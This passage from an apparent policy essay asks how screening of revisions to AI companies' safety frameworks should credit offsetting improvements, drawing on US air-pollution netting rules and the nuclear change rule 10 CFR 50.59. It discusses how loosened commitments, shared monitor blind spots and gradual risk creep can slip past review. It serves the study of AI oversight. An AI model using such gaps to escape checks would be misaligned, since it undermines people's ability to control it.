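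*r* = (*h* − *v*) / (1 − *v*).

If *v* is 10 per cent, the reports must stop about 22 per cent of such releases when *h* is 30 per cent, and about 78 per cent when *h* is 80 per cent. The required share therefore depends heavily on how likely the developer was to honour its duty. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause for long because of a policy like this, which implies that *h* is not much higher than *v*. People who planned their careers around the pause commitment presumably thought the gap was larger. The formula clarifies this disagreement, but a screener cannot use it to determine who is right.

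The parts of Revision B interact as well. A duty to halt takes effect only if the developer admits that its model has crossed the threshold, and Karnofsky argues that the duty discourages the developer from admitting this. If the developer would admit it half the time, and then honour the duty 60 per cent of the time, *h* is 30 per cent. Removing the duty might also lead the developer to report more frankly, which would increase *r*. He makes a stronger claim about the Roadmap, which he considers incompatible with the old policy because staff need to know whether to work on achievable goals or on whatever would make the risk very low.

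A revision's total effect also includes the reactions of other companies, which worried Williams and Freund. A screener working from one company's changelog can hardly estimate those reactions.

Developers also don't usually publish numbers that a screener could put into such formulas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the expected harm from known misalignment, or known tendencies of the company's models to act against the company's intentions, as "low". It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely". A revision could raise one of these risks and lower the other without changing either description. Better evidence takes time to collect. Anthropic found that by the time laboratory studies of biological risk finish, more powerful models are available.

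The developer is also likely to make the estimates itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. One commenter pointed out that the policy doesn't oblige them to follow the report's weighing of risks and benefits. Even an unbiased company can misjudge what it is able to do. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him that the company was on track to withstand state-backed hackers, the goal that Karnofsky considers out of reach without a long slowdown.

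### The cost of refusing to estimate

Defenders of netting can accept all these difficulties and reply that a strict screener makes an estimate too, because giving an improvement no credit values it at zero, which is rarely anyone's best guess. Keeping the old policy also has drawbacks. Karnofsky says it distorted Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment every day, and he wishes the change had come much faster.

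Williams and Freund compare the rewrite with what else Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind its competitors. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the commitment openly and add other measures. Someone who looked only at the deleted commitment would miss that comparison.

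A revision that passes the net test may still be worse than one the developer could easily have written, and that can also count against it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could, without much burden, have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. If a revision can avoid review by being no worse overall than the old policy, the developer has little reason to look for a better one.

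The argument that delay does harm works well against rejecting a revision because of one loosened clause. It is weaker against a strict screen, which leaves the estimate of total effect to a reviewer with more time and better access. Karnofsky himself wants some friction and significant scrutiny when Anthropic revises its policy. Public debate about the 2026 rewrite began only after the new policy took effect. A net screen that accepted Anthropic's own view of the total effect would have let the rewrite through without further checks.

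## The view that only certain improvements may count as offsets

On this view, an improvement can excuse a loosened commitment at screening only if it meets conditions fixed in advance. This is a middle position between ignoring every improvement and accepting the developer's own view of the overall effect. If no improvement qualifies, the loosened commitment goes to review, where the reviewer may still accept it.

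The middle view demands less of the screener than weighing all of a revision's gains against all of its losses, which requires a weight for every commitment. The screener compares each loosened commitment only with the improvement meant to replace it. If both must do the same job, the screener doesn't have to decide how many better classifiers are worth one reporting channel.

US air-pollution law has taken a similar approach since the 1970s. It lets a factory owner avoid a permit review by counting cuts in pollution against increases, and it defines which cuts qualify.

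### How a plant nets its emissions

Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, the owner of a large factory or power station needs a permit before making a change that significantly increases its pollution. In an area that meets federal air-quality standards, the owner must use the best available control technology, show that the air will still meet the standards, and go through a public hearing. Deciding whether a change needs a permit is therefore a kind of screening for the review that the permit process provides.

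Congress left open whether an owner should look at increases alone or at the balance of increases and decreases. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., chose the balance across the whole plant, according to the history in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a July 2026 ruling published on FindLaw. The court required any decrease to occur at the same plant and at roughly the same time as the increase. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built a two-step test on that decision.

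The test appears in 40 CFR 52.21, EPA's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2020), which covers areas with clean air. At step one, the owner works out whether the change alone would cause a significant increase in a pollutant. For nitrogen oxides and for sulphur dioxide, "significant" means 40 tons a year or more, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). If the increase is smaller, the owner needs no permit under this programme. Otherwise, the owner moves to step two and adds in the plant's other increases and decreases from five years before construction starts until the new emissions begin. The change needs a permit only if this total is also significant.

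A decrease counts at step two only if regulators have not already relied on it in issuing the plant a permit that is still in force. It must also be enforceable in practice from the time construction begins and have "approximately the same qualitative significance for public health and welfare" as the increase. The owner measures the decrease from the old actual emissions or the old legal limit, whichever is lower, down to the new actual emissions.

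Suppose a plant wants to add a boiler that could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is well over 40 tons, so the owner goes to step two. Three years ago the plant increased emissions from another unit by 15 tons. Two years ago it permanently shut an old boiler that had a legal limit of 90 tons but actually emitted 70. If the shutdown passes the other tests, the net increase is

100 + 15 − 70 = 45 tons a year,

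and the owner needs a permit. Had the owner received credit for the full legal limit of 90 tons, the net increase would have been only 25 tons, and the new boiler would have escaped review on the strength of 20 tons that nobody was emitting. The owner can still avoid the permit by making a further enforceable cut of 10 tons before construction begins, which brings the total down to 35. The plant's pollution would nevertheless rise by 35 tons over the period, because the law tolerates increases below the threshold.

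### The conditions and the failures they prevent

A rule for AI frameworks could borrow most of these tests, although some of them need adapting.

An offset should address the same hazard and do the same job as the commitment it replaces. Otherwise, a developer could give up protection against biological weapons and point to progress on cybersecurity. Air pollution law treats each pollutant separately, so a cut in sulphur dioxide cannot excuse an increase in nitrogen oxides. With AI, an improvement can address the same hazard and still not do the same job. For biological weapons, a better test for dangerous knowledge cannot replace a rule against releasing a model that fails it, because the test only detects the danger and does not stop the release.

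The improvement should also depend on the loosening, or the two should jointly solve the same problem. If a developer could make the improvement and keep the old commitment, the improvement is no reason to drop the commitment. This condition also removes an incentive to delay a useful change until it can offset a loosening. The nuclear change rule similarly considers whether changes are linked. Air law doesn't require a link at step two, where an owner may use any creditable emissions cut at the plant within the five-year window, even if it is unrelated to the new boiler.

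An offset should be in force no later than the loosening, because a promised improvement may arrive late or never. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it also set a goal of matching its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks, but it had only moderate confidence that it would reach that goal by January 2027. If that goal was an offset for the pause commitment, the company was prepared to have neither the commitment nor the improvement for most of a year.

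An offset should be at least as binding as what it replaces, since a developer can abandon an intention more easily than a promise. Regulators applied this idea to Puerto Rican Cement, a company whose kilns were running at 60 per cent of capacity and emitting 1,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. As the National Research Council recounts, the company wanted to build a new kiln that would emit 578 tons at the same rate of use, but 1,250 tons at full allowable capacity. EPA required a permit. The company objected that this would discourage modernization that reduced pollution, but in 1989 a federal appeals court sided with EPA. A cleaner kiln might lead the company to produce more, so it could avoid the permit only by binding itself never to raise emissions significantly above the old level.

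A screener can compare the wording of the old and new commitments even without knowing how far they bind developers in practice. If the old commitment has a definite trigger and a required action, the new one should too.

Outsiders should be able to check that the improvement has happened. A binding commitment doesn't guarantee this, because a company can make a firm promise about something that nobody else can see. Air pollution law partly addresses the problem by requiring that a decrease in emissions be enforceable in practice. An AI developer might address it by publishing its test method, or by giving an outside assessor enough access to confirm that the company did the work.

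A developer also shouldn't get credit for something it already owes. In areas with dirty air, the law goes further than netting. To get a permit, the owner of a new plant must obtain emissions cuts elsewhere, and those cuts must not be "otherwise required". The netting rule has a similar effect because it counts cuts from the lower of actual emissions and the legal limit. A plant therefore gets no credit for coming back down to a limit it has been breaking or, as with the old boiler, for giving up a right to pollute that it wasn't using.

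AI developers could claim both kinds of empty credit. A developer that has been running poor tests might present competent ones as an improvement, even though it arguably owed competent tests all along. Another might promise to continue an existing practice, as Anthropic did in July 2026 with its duty to disclose redactions. In this second case the air rule is perhaps too severe for AI, because committing to a practice makes it harder to drop later, and the developer is also giving up only a commitment in exchange. But if a screener gives credit for existing practices, most companies will have many to offer.

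Finally, one improvement shouldn't offset several loosenings. A developer that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does could cite the same new form of external review each time. Air law prevents this by refusing credit for an emissions decrease that supported an earlier permit. Maine's version, *06-096-100 Me. Code R. § 94*, also refuses credit for decreases that the state has relied on to show it is meeting air-quality standards. Someone screening AI frameworks would need to keep a list of offsets and the loosenings they had covered.

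The same list would help with Chris Painter's worry about danger rising too gradually to set off an alarm. Because step two covers the past five years, an owner has to count earlier increases as well as earlier cuts. But a plant that makes several separate changes of 39 tons each never reaches step two unless regulators decide that the changes are one project.

An improvement that meets all these conditions is eligible, but it must also be large enough, and judging its size still requires an estimate. In the areas with the worst ozone pollution, the law requires owners to offset each ton of new emissions with more than a ton of cuts. A screener could ask for a similar surplus to allow for error in the estimate.

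### What netting did to emissions

Hahn and Hester (1987) estimated in *The Market for Bads* that firms had used netting about 8,000 times by the end of 1985, saving about $4 billion. They judged the effect on air quality to be very slightly negative, since individual uses could let emissions rise a little. In *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems*, Hahn (1989) gave a range of 5,000 to 12,000 uses and called the environmental effect "probably insignificant in aggregate". His range for the savings, $525 million to over $12 billion, was wide because regulators had collected little information about netting.

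These estimates are the best support for the middle view because they suggest that regulators can credit offsets at screening thousands of times without much damage. The estimates have two other weaknesses besides their age and the poor data.

Hahn and Hester found little or no net change in emissions under netting, but without it many of the new units would have had to meet much stricter limits, and emissions might have fallen. They acknowledge this problem for a related scheme called bubbles, which let a firm rearrange controls among existing sources under a total limit. They say that nobody can know whether regulators would otherwise have required further cuts, and that their estimates ignore any cuts forgone.

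The breakdown of the savings suggests that using netting to pass the screen changed what plants had to do. According to Hahn, firms saved between $25 million and $300 million in permitting costs, and between $500 million and $12 billion in emission control costs. At both the low and high ends of these ranges, at least 95 per cent of the savings came from installing less pollution control. An AI developer that uses netting to pass a screen might likewise avoid a safeguard that a reviewer would have demanded.

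The other weakness is that later official reviews criticised the programme as a whole much more harshly. Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration's *A Breath of Fresh Air* (2003), in which a panel concluded that New Source Review worked for newly built plants but not for existing ones. Many large, dirty plants had expanded over 25 years without installing cleaner equipment, and the panel attributed thousands of premature deaths to the delay. It blamed weak early enforcement, broad loopholes, missing emissions data and a system that let owners decide whether they needed a permit. Netting was one of several ways for an existing plant to avoid a permit, so these findings don't establish how much of the harm netting caused.

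The evidence on what permits achieved is also hard to interpret. The National Research Council reports an EPA estimate that controls required by permits in clean-air areas between 1997 and 2001 prevented a potential increase of 1.4 million tons of pollution a year. About 90 per cent of the benefit came from new power stations, so rather little came from changes at existing plants, where owners use netting. But the estimate leaves out the pollution that owners prevented by limiting their emissions to avoid the permit process, and netting presumably produced some of those cuts. When the National Research Council tried to assess a later set of rule changes, only a few states had put them into effect and regulators had issued few permits under them.

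### How the conditions have loosened

Owners can now avoid some of the conditions. In 2018 Scott Pruitt, then head of EPA, issued a memo that let them count decreases as well as increases at step one, if they all came from the same project. EPA made this a formal rule in November 2020. A project whose increases and decreases roughly cancel out therefore never reaches step two, where the tests of timing and enforceability apply.

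Under the current rules, the decrease at step one must belong to the same project but need not be enforceable, while at step two it must be enforceable but can come from anywhere in the plant.

EPA (2024) proposed to close part of this gap by requiring that decreases counted at step one be enforceable too. It withdrew the proposal a year later, after a change of administration, and explained why in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2025). The agency had decided in 2002 not to turn owners' projections of their future emissions into legal limits, partly because regulators might not be able to handle the work, and it now saw no reason to treat projected decreases differently from projected increases. It also agreed with commenters that enforceable limits could restrict how a plant operates and discourage projects that improve efficiency.

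The comparison between increases and decreases is somewhat persuasive because the regulation contains a safeguard. A project that actually causes significant increases under both steps counts as a major modification, whatever its owner projected, so the owner should have had a permit. That safeguard depends on someone measuring the emissions afterwards, and the National Academy of Public Administration found large gaps in those data.

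AI frameworks have no automatic equivalent. If a revision passes screening because of a promised improvement and the improvement fails, nothing reopens the decision. A conditional screen could restore the old commitment if the offset isn't working by a stated date.

Environmental groups challenged the accounting rule in court. The Environmental Defense Fund argued in its reply brief that the rule allows changes to increase emissions for years without review. Its main example was the Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority was building two gas turbines there without a New Source Review permit, relying on the later retirement of existing units. The old and new units could run together for a time. The court accepted that a member of the group who lived nearby had reason to fear the extra pollution and could therefore bring the case.

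In July 2026 the court nevertheless upheld the rule. It reasoned that a project that doesn't increase emissions on balance can't increase the plant's emissions. The court had never required decreases to be immediate, but it acknowledged that timing might rule out particular uses of the rule. That leaves room for lawsuits over individual projects, as Guillén (2026) reported in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*.

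Another condition is that a decrease counted at step two must be enforceable from the start of construction, and this may loosen soon. In May 2026 EPA proposed to redefine when construction begins, so that owners could put up non-emitting structures before they have a permit, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). The change would probably give owners longer to make a decrease enforceable.

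In air law, regulators kept the tests but created a way to claim credit earlier in the process, where the tests don't apply. Anyone proposing conditions for AI offsets should expect similar pressure.

### What Revisions A and B would have to change

Revision A replaces quarterly tests with half-yearly ones at twice the effort. Revision B replaces a duty to halt deployment with a duty to publish risk reports. Neither meets all the conditions as it stands.

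| Condition | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| Same hazard, same job | Yes for the average delay, no for the longest wait | Same hazard, different job |
| Linked to the loosening | Yes, the cancelled rounds pay for the deeper ones | Disputed |
| In force in time | Only if the first deeper round comes early | Yes, if the first report comes out before the duty ends |
| At least as binding | Only if the framework defines "effort" | No |
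| Outsiders can check it | The dates, but not the effort without access | Publication, but not the quality without access |
| Not already owed | Not where it merely repairs inadequate tests | Not if a law already requires the reports |
| Not counted twice | Depends on earlier revisions | Depends on earlier revisions |

Revision A has a timing problem. Suppose the developer last tested in January. Under the old schedule it would have tested again in April, but under the new one it waits until July. For those three months, it has skipped a round of tests without yet running the deeper round meant to make up for it. The developer could fix this by running the first deeper round in April and only then moving to six-month intervals.

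Making the extra effort binding is harder. If the developer promises only "more comprehensive" tests, it has replaced a date that anyone can check with a vague description. It could instead promise a number of staff hours or an amount of computing power, but specific figures go out of date, which is why Anthropic dropped one in 2024. A requirement that an outside assessor confirm each round of tests used the best known methods might last longer.

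Even if Revision A is well drafted, its improvement has to be large enough to offset the weakening. If the quarterly tests catch a dangerous capability half the time, a screener who wanted a margin for error might ask for the average delay before detection to fall by a fifth, from 4.5 months to 3.6. The deeper tests would then have to catch the capability about 91 per cent of the time, rather than the 80 per cent needed to break even. Unless the developer has evidence for both detection rates, the screener cannot give credit and Revision A goes to review. That evidence could come from trials in which the developer's testers look for a capability that colleagues have deliberately hidden in a model.

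Revision B would fail screening however the reports were drafted, because a report doesn't keep a dangerous model away from users. Karnofsky might say that the two sides of the exchange are linked, since he thinks the threat of a forced pause discourages frank reporting, but the offset would still serve a different purpose from the original duty. To get credit at screening, a developer would have to offer something closer to that duty. It could promise, for instance, to release a model that is past the threshold and lacks the stated safeguards only to a short list of vetted customers. That is weaker than a halt, so a screener might still send it to review, but at least both commitments restrict the same thing.

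### Too much judgement, or too few offsets

Supporters of strict screening can object that the conditions only replace one dispute with others. A screener no longer has to weigh a whole revision but must decide whether two commitments serve the same purpose, whether two changes belong together and whether one promise is as binding as another. Air regulators struggle with such questions even though they can measure pollution in tons. At the hearing on the accounting rule, Judge Brad Garcia pressed the lawyers on how closely a decrease must relate to the increase it offsets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026). EPA had tried to settle this in its 2024 proposal with terms such as "substantially related" and "economic viability", but it abandoned the attempt partly because it had not defined those terms and different authorities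 might have interpreted them differently.

Judgement is riskiest when the person making it stands to benefit. The environmental groups feared that plant owners would bundle unrelated activities into one project to get the credit. EPA replied that nobody had identified real examples of wrongly grouped projects, but examples might be hard to find because owners largely police themselves. An AI developer that screened its own revisions would have the same freedom to decide that two changes belong together. The conditions therefore need an independent screener, or at least a default that sends doubtful cases to review.

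Supporters of netting have the opposite complaint, that credit will rarely be available because so few real improvements match what a developer gives up. Wisconsin had a similar problem with pollution permits. In 1981 the state began letting paper mills and sewage works on the Fox River trade permits to discharge waste. Early studies put the potential savings at about $7 million a year, but Hahn reports only one trade in six years. Each restriction on trading had a purpose, but together they left almost nothing to trade. Firms had to show that they needed the permits, couldn't trade merely to lower their operating costs, and didn't know what a permit would be worth after it expired.

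This objection is weaker than it looks for AI frameworks, because a developer whose offset fails the conditions faces a review rather than a refusal, whereas a plant owner who fails the netting test has to install expensive equipment. But if nearly every loosening fails the conditions, the conditional screen gives almost the same results as the strict one and takes more work.

Anthropic's July 2026 update suggests that this view could send a revision to review over what may be a small loss. Anthropic gave up a wider guaranteed readership for its full Risk Reports, which had let staff scrutinize them, and took on a duty to disclose redactions, which informs outsiders. Under this view, the new duty does not count as an offset, because it serves a different purpose from the wider readership and only continued an existing practice.

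Under air law, an owner whose project adds less than 40 tons of pollution doesn't need an offset. A similar exemption for minor weakenings of a safety commitment might save reviewers more work than offset credit would, but someone would have to decide which weakenings are minor, because there is no measure like tons.

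## How the nuclear plant change rule treats offsetting benefits

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a US nuclear plant may make a change that raises risk slightly without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. The industry has set numerical limits for "slightly". The operator must stay within the limit for each kind of effect separately, so it can't make an accident more than slightly more likely and skip the NRC on the grounds that the accident would also be milder.

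### From a proposed change to a licence amendment

Before applying the rule, the operator's engineers have to establish that the change is safe and effective. The rule determines only whether the operator needs the NRC's approval before making the change. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), the rule aims in part to have the agency review any change that could affect the basis on which it issued the plant's licence. Even a safe change may therefore need approval.

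The operator first checks whether the rule applies. A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, always needs an amendment. Changes to security, emergency plans and quality assurance fall under more specific regulations. Maintenance that restores equipment to its original design usually falls outside the rule. One project can come under several regulations. If an operator rearranges some piping and also changes the settings that trigger the reactor's protection system, the change to the settings needs an amendment because they are in the technical specifications, while the change to the piping falls under 10 CFR 50.59.

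The operator then does an initial screen, comparing the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyses how the plant would cope with a set of accidents. The operator checks whether the change would harm any function on which those analyses rely, the way the plant performs that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. If it finds no such harm, it can make the change. NEI 96-07, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance on the rule, gives the example of a drain valve that tends to leak. The safety analyses rely on the valve only to keep the system sealed when shut, so the operator can, without further evaluation, replace it with a type that seals better.

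A change that might do harm goes on to an evaluation against eight criteria. The government's online edition of federal regulations gives the current text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the safety report already covers;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
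3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material; or
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report describes and that supports the plant's design or safety analyses.

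If the change would do none of these things, the operator can make it but must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. These criteria were in force in July 2026, when the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, as Power Magazine reported.

Both of the operator's steps are screening in the sense used here for AI frameworks, because neither determines whether the change is acceptable. The NRC does that review when it considers the amendment.

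### Changes that do both good and harm

In 2000, the industry and the NRC worked out how to treat mixed changes, which have both good and bad effects. The Nuclear Energy Institute submitted what it called a final draft of its guidance in February, and NRC staff asked for clarifications. *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095* (Byrne, 2000), sent on behalf of a South Carolina utility, contained the industry's proposed answers. They included a new passage on adverse effects requiring evaluation of every mixed change. The NRC endorsed a revised version of the guidance that November.

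The new passage reappears in a marked-up Nuclear Energy Institute draft on digital equipment (2016), which repeats much of the endorsed text, including the instruction that a mixed change "should be screened in". The industry had originally proposed that the evaluation "may" focus on the adverse effects, but the later text uses "should". The size of the adverse effect also makes no difference at the initial screen.

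This is close to the strict view of AI revisions, except that the operator measures harm against what the safety analyses assume, so using up spare capacity doesn't count as harm. Suppose an emergency diesel generator starts in 10 seconds, and a new relay would slow it to 12. If the analyses assume that it starts within 12 seconds, they remain valid and the change passes the initial screen. If the relay would slow it to 13 seconds, the change would fail the screen, even if the operator had new analyses showing that the reactor would still have enough cooling and radiation doses would stay within legal limits. The operator can use those analyses in the evaluation that follows.

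NRC staff proposed a stricter initial screen, under which a change would go to evaluation if the operator needed an engineering assessment or revised analysis to tell whether an effect was adverse. The industry replied that practically every change relies on engineering assessments, so practically every change would go to evaluation. The final wording lets operators use engineering information at the initial screen, but a change goes to evaluation if the operator must re-run the safety analyses to show that the plant still meets its requirements. This is a sensible place to draw the line for AI frameworks too. A screener could read the evidence a developer already has, but a revision would go to review if defending it required a new risk assessment.

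Revision A replaces quarterly capability tests with deeper half-yearly ones. Its closest nuclear parallel is a change in how often staff inspect a plant. Suppose an operator moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so that staff make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The new schedule needs an evaluation because the safety report assumes that a break in a high-energy pipe could go unnoticed for four hours. A plant also needs an evaluation if it tests its backup batteries less often than its safety report states. Under the rule on mixed changes, it would need one even if it made each test more thorough.

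A few kinds of change require evaluation even if they look like improvements. One is raising or lowering a design limit for a barrier against radiation. Another is fundamentally changing how the plant performs a function, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one or the reverse.

Digital upgrades can have both benefits and adverse effects. According to the 2016 draft, digital equipment is typically more reliable than the equipment it replaces and can detect its own faults. But if two backup systems run identical software, they are no longer independent, because the same bug could disable both. The draft treats that loss of independence as adverse. An AI company could make a similar change by replacing two different monitoring systems with two copies of a better one. Each copy would catch more problems than the system it replaced, but both would miss the same ones.

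### Eight criteria with no trading between them

The Nuclear Energy Institute's February 2000 draft instructs operators that reach the evaluation to assess the change against each criterion separately. An increase in how often an accident occurs, for example, "cannot be compensated for by additional mitigation of consequences". The regulation alone leads to the same conclusion, because any one of the eight effects requires an amendment and nothing in the text allows a good result on one criterion to cancel a bad result on another.

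The institute's draft gives no explicit reason for this, but its account of defence in depth suggests one. An operator that could trade freely between preventing accidents and limiting their damage might gradually come to rely on only one.

The guidance also protects redundancy more directly, by requiring an operator to get approval for any change that reduces the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence of its equipment. Under this rule, the developer in the earlier example, which removes one of three barriers and improves another, would need approval however good the improvement. A newer set of reactor regulations, 10 CFR Part 53, has a separate criterion for defence in depth. In the copy on CustomsMobile, a change that an operator makes without approval must not cause "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth".

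Separate criteria would have little effect if an operator could define a change however it liked. By default, the operator must evaluate each element of a project separately. It may evaluate elements together if they depend on each other or if it makes them together to solve one design or operational problem. For example, if a new pump needs more cooling water, the operator can evaluate the pump and the cooling together. It must evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if it makes them at the same time. The same test applies at the initial screen.

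Linking allows a gain to count only against a loss of the same kind. Suppose the new pump gives off enough heat to make nearby equipment more likely to fail. The pump might need an amendment under the criterion on malfunctions if it were evaluated alone, but might not if it were evaluated with the extra cooling. Better air filters in the control room wouldn't help, because they would reduce the dose to staff after an accident but wouldn't cool the equipment.

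The second way of linking changes, by a shared problem, is looser than the first because an operator could describe a problem broadly enough to cover almost any change it wanted to make that year. EPA had the same difficulty defining how closely an emissions cut must relate to the increase it offsets. A nuclear operator gains less from a broad definition, since its combined changes must still pass all eight criteria.

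### The size of a minimal increase

Until 1999 the rule made no exception for minimal increases in the probability or consequences of an accident. An operator needed approval if either "may be increased" (proposed revision, Federal Register, 1998). In March 1998 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to let operators make minimal increases without approval. The regulation doesn't define "minimal", so the industry's draft guidance gives limits for operators who calculate the effects of a change.

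| Effect of the change | Limit without NRC approval | Exceptions and further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An accident becomes more frequent | A rise of 10 per cent | A larger rise is allowed if the new frequency stays below one in a million a year, or below a threshold specific to the plant |
| Equipment becomes more likely to malfunction | A doubling | The change may still break the limit on accident frequency |
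| An accident causes a higher radiation dose | 10 per cent of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit | The new dose must also stay within the NRC's guideline for that accident; where the dose already exceeds the guideline, it may rise by 0.1 rem |

The condition on malfunctions matters because a small part can have a large effect. Doubling the likelihood that a single component fails may be harmless, but if a plant's whole emergency power system became twice as likely to fail, a total loss of power would probably become more than 10 per cent more frequent. The change would then need approval under the first criterion.

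The dose limit is the most complicated, and the institute works through several cases. For an accident while handling fuel, the legal limit for a person at the site boundary is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid, and the NRC's guideline is 75. If the calculated dose is now 50 rem, the operator may raise it by 10 per cent of the 250 rem left below the legal limit, or 25 rem, so it can go to 70 without approval. At a plant where the dose is 25 rem, the allowance is 27.5, so going to 65 needs approval. This is true even though the second plant would end up with the lower dose, because the rule limits how far a plant can move, without approval, from what the NRC accepted.

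A plant closer to the legal limit has less room for increases. If control room staff would receive 4 rem in an accident and the limit is 5, the operator can raise that dose by only 0.1 rem without approval.

These percentages are partly a matter of convention. While the NRC was drafting the revised rule, its own advisory committee complained that the rationale for the 10 per cent dose figure "lacks sufficient justification". Operators often don't use the frequency figure. They normally assess changes in accident frequency by engineering judgement, and they don't have to calculate the probability of an accident for this purpose. Even a tiny increase needs approval if it means the plant no longer meets the applicable engineering standards.

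Applying this scheme to AI would probably require even more judgement. A screener can't use an exemption for increases of up to 10 per cent when the developer describes the risk only as "low". As a substitute, the nuclear guidance lets an operator treat an increase as negligible if it is so small or uncertain that nobody could reasonably conclude that the frequency had changed. Uncertainty is much greater for AI, so that wording would excuse far too much. A screener might instead exempt only changes whose worst plausible effect is small.

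### Lower total risk with approval, higher total risk without

Suppose an accident has a frequency of one in 10,000 a year and would give someone at the site boundary a dose of 20 rem. The operator proposes a change that makes the accident 15 per cent more frequent but halves the dose. The expected dose falls from

0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 rem a year

to

0.000115 × 10 = 0.00115 rem a year,

or by 42.5 per cent. On a net test the change would pass easily. Under 10 CFR 50.59 it needs an amendment, because the frequency has risen by more than 10 per cent and is still well above one in a million. If the accident had started at a frequency of eight in 10 million a year, the same rise would take it to 9.2 in 10 million. The change would then meet the exception, and the operator could go ahead, provided it met none of the other criteria.

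The operator in the first case may still get its amendment, but it has to make the argument to the NRC. This requirement delays a change that probably makes the plant safer, or prevents it if the operator gives up, as some operators did before 1999.

Less obviously, separate criteria can be more lenient than a net test. Take the fuel-handling accident in which the dose may rise from 50 to 70 rem, and suppose the same change also makes the accident 10 per cent more frequent. Each increase is within its limit. But the expected dose rises by

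1.10 × 1.40 − 1 = 54 per cent,

and unless the change meets another criterion, the operator doesn't need to ask anyone. The 15 per cent change, which cuts the expected dose by almost half, does need approval.

This happens because each criterion has its own allowance, and the allowances multiply. An AI screen with no exemption for minor weakenings would avoid the problem because it would flag both changes. A screen that exempted small weakenings one at a time would have the problem, but it could limit the damage by also requiring a rough estimate of the total effect and flagging a revision if either the total or any single part looked too large. The estimate could then only add flags, so a developer would gain nothing by exaggerating a revision's benefits.

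Allowances can also accumulate, because an operator compares each new change with the plant as it is now, including earlier changes made without approval. Eight successive increases of 10 per cent would more than double the frequency of an accident. The plant that needed approval to go from 25 to 65 rem could reach 65 without it in two steps of 20, if it had genuine reasons for two separate changes.

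The guidance contains some protection against a gradual rise in danger. Plant operators class accidents by expected frequency, and a change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always needs approval. The guideline doses also act as a ceiling. An AI framework that allowed small weakenings would need fixed ceilings of its own, because a purely relative allowance permits the gradual rise that worried Chris Painter.

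### Compensation within a single function

Although operators can't trade one criterion against another, they can sometimes replace one way of doing a job with another. The best example is replacing an automatic action with a manual one. Under the industry's spring 2000 wording, such a change always requires evaluation. In that evaluation, under the February draft, the change counts as increasing the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally if the operator meets four conditions.

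The operator has to write the action, including the time allowed for it, into the plant's procedures and training. It also has to demonstrate that staff can finish in time under the workload and conditions they would face. In its evaluation, the operator must consider whether staff could recover from credible mistakes, how long that would take, and how the change affects the plant's other systems.

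Here training and procedures do count as compensation, because they help the plant perform the same function as before. But under the conditions, the operator can't rely on a promise to train people later or assume that they will act perfectly in an emergency. An AI developer that wanted to replace an automatic block on dangerous requests with human reviewers could face very similar conditions. It would have to show that the reviewers could keep up at the busiest times and catch a mistake before a dangerous answer reached the user.

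In its own decisions, the NRC can also accept a cautious assumption as compensation for optimistic ones. In one of the institute's examples, a plant's analysis of a major loss of coolant assumed that the reactor was running at 105 per cent of its normal power. The NRC noticed that some of the other assumptions were too optimistic, but accepted the analysis as cautious overall because the assumed power was so high. The operator later wanted to redo the calculation at 100 per cent and use the extra margin elsewhere. It had to do an evaluation first, because the optimistic assumptions had been acceptable only with the higher power figure.

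So the NRC was willing to net one assumption against another during its review, but the operator couldn't later withdraw the offsetting assumption without going back to the NRC. In a similar example, the NRC had not accepted such an offset, and the operator had used the 105 per cent figure only to leave room for a future power increase that it then abandoned. Going back to 100 per cent didn't count as a change of method, although the operator still had to screen it as an ordinary change to the plant. For AI frameworks, these examples suggest that a reviewer who approves a weakening because of an offset should record the connection. If the developer later weakens the offset, even in a way that looks minor, the revision should go back to review.

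The rule is stricter about improvements that come only from a new calculation. Suppose the pressure inside a reactor's containment building mustn't exceed 50 pounds per square inch, and the operator calculates a peak of 45 in an accident. If it revises its method and gets 40, the plant seems to have more room for future changes, even though the building hasn't changed. The operator needs approval for the new method, unless the NRC has already approved it for this purpose or the difference is within the method's margin of error. A revision that gives 48 needs no approval, because it leaves the operator with less room.

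Developers of AI models also revise how they judge their models' safety, often for good reasons. But a new test that makes a model look less dangerous is an improvement only if the old test was wrong. Under the nuclear approach, a screener would let a developer adopt a more pessimistic method without review, but would require review of a more optimistic one before the developer relied on it to loosen anything else.

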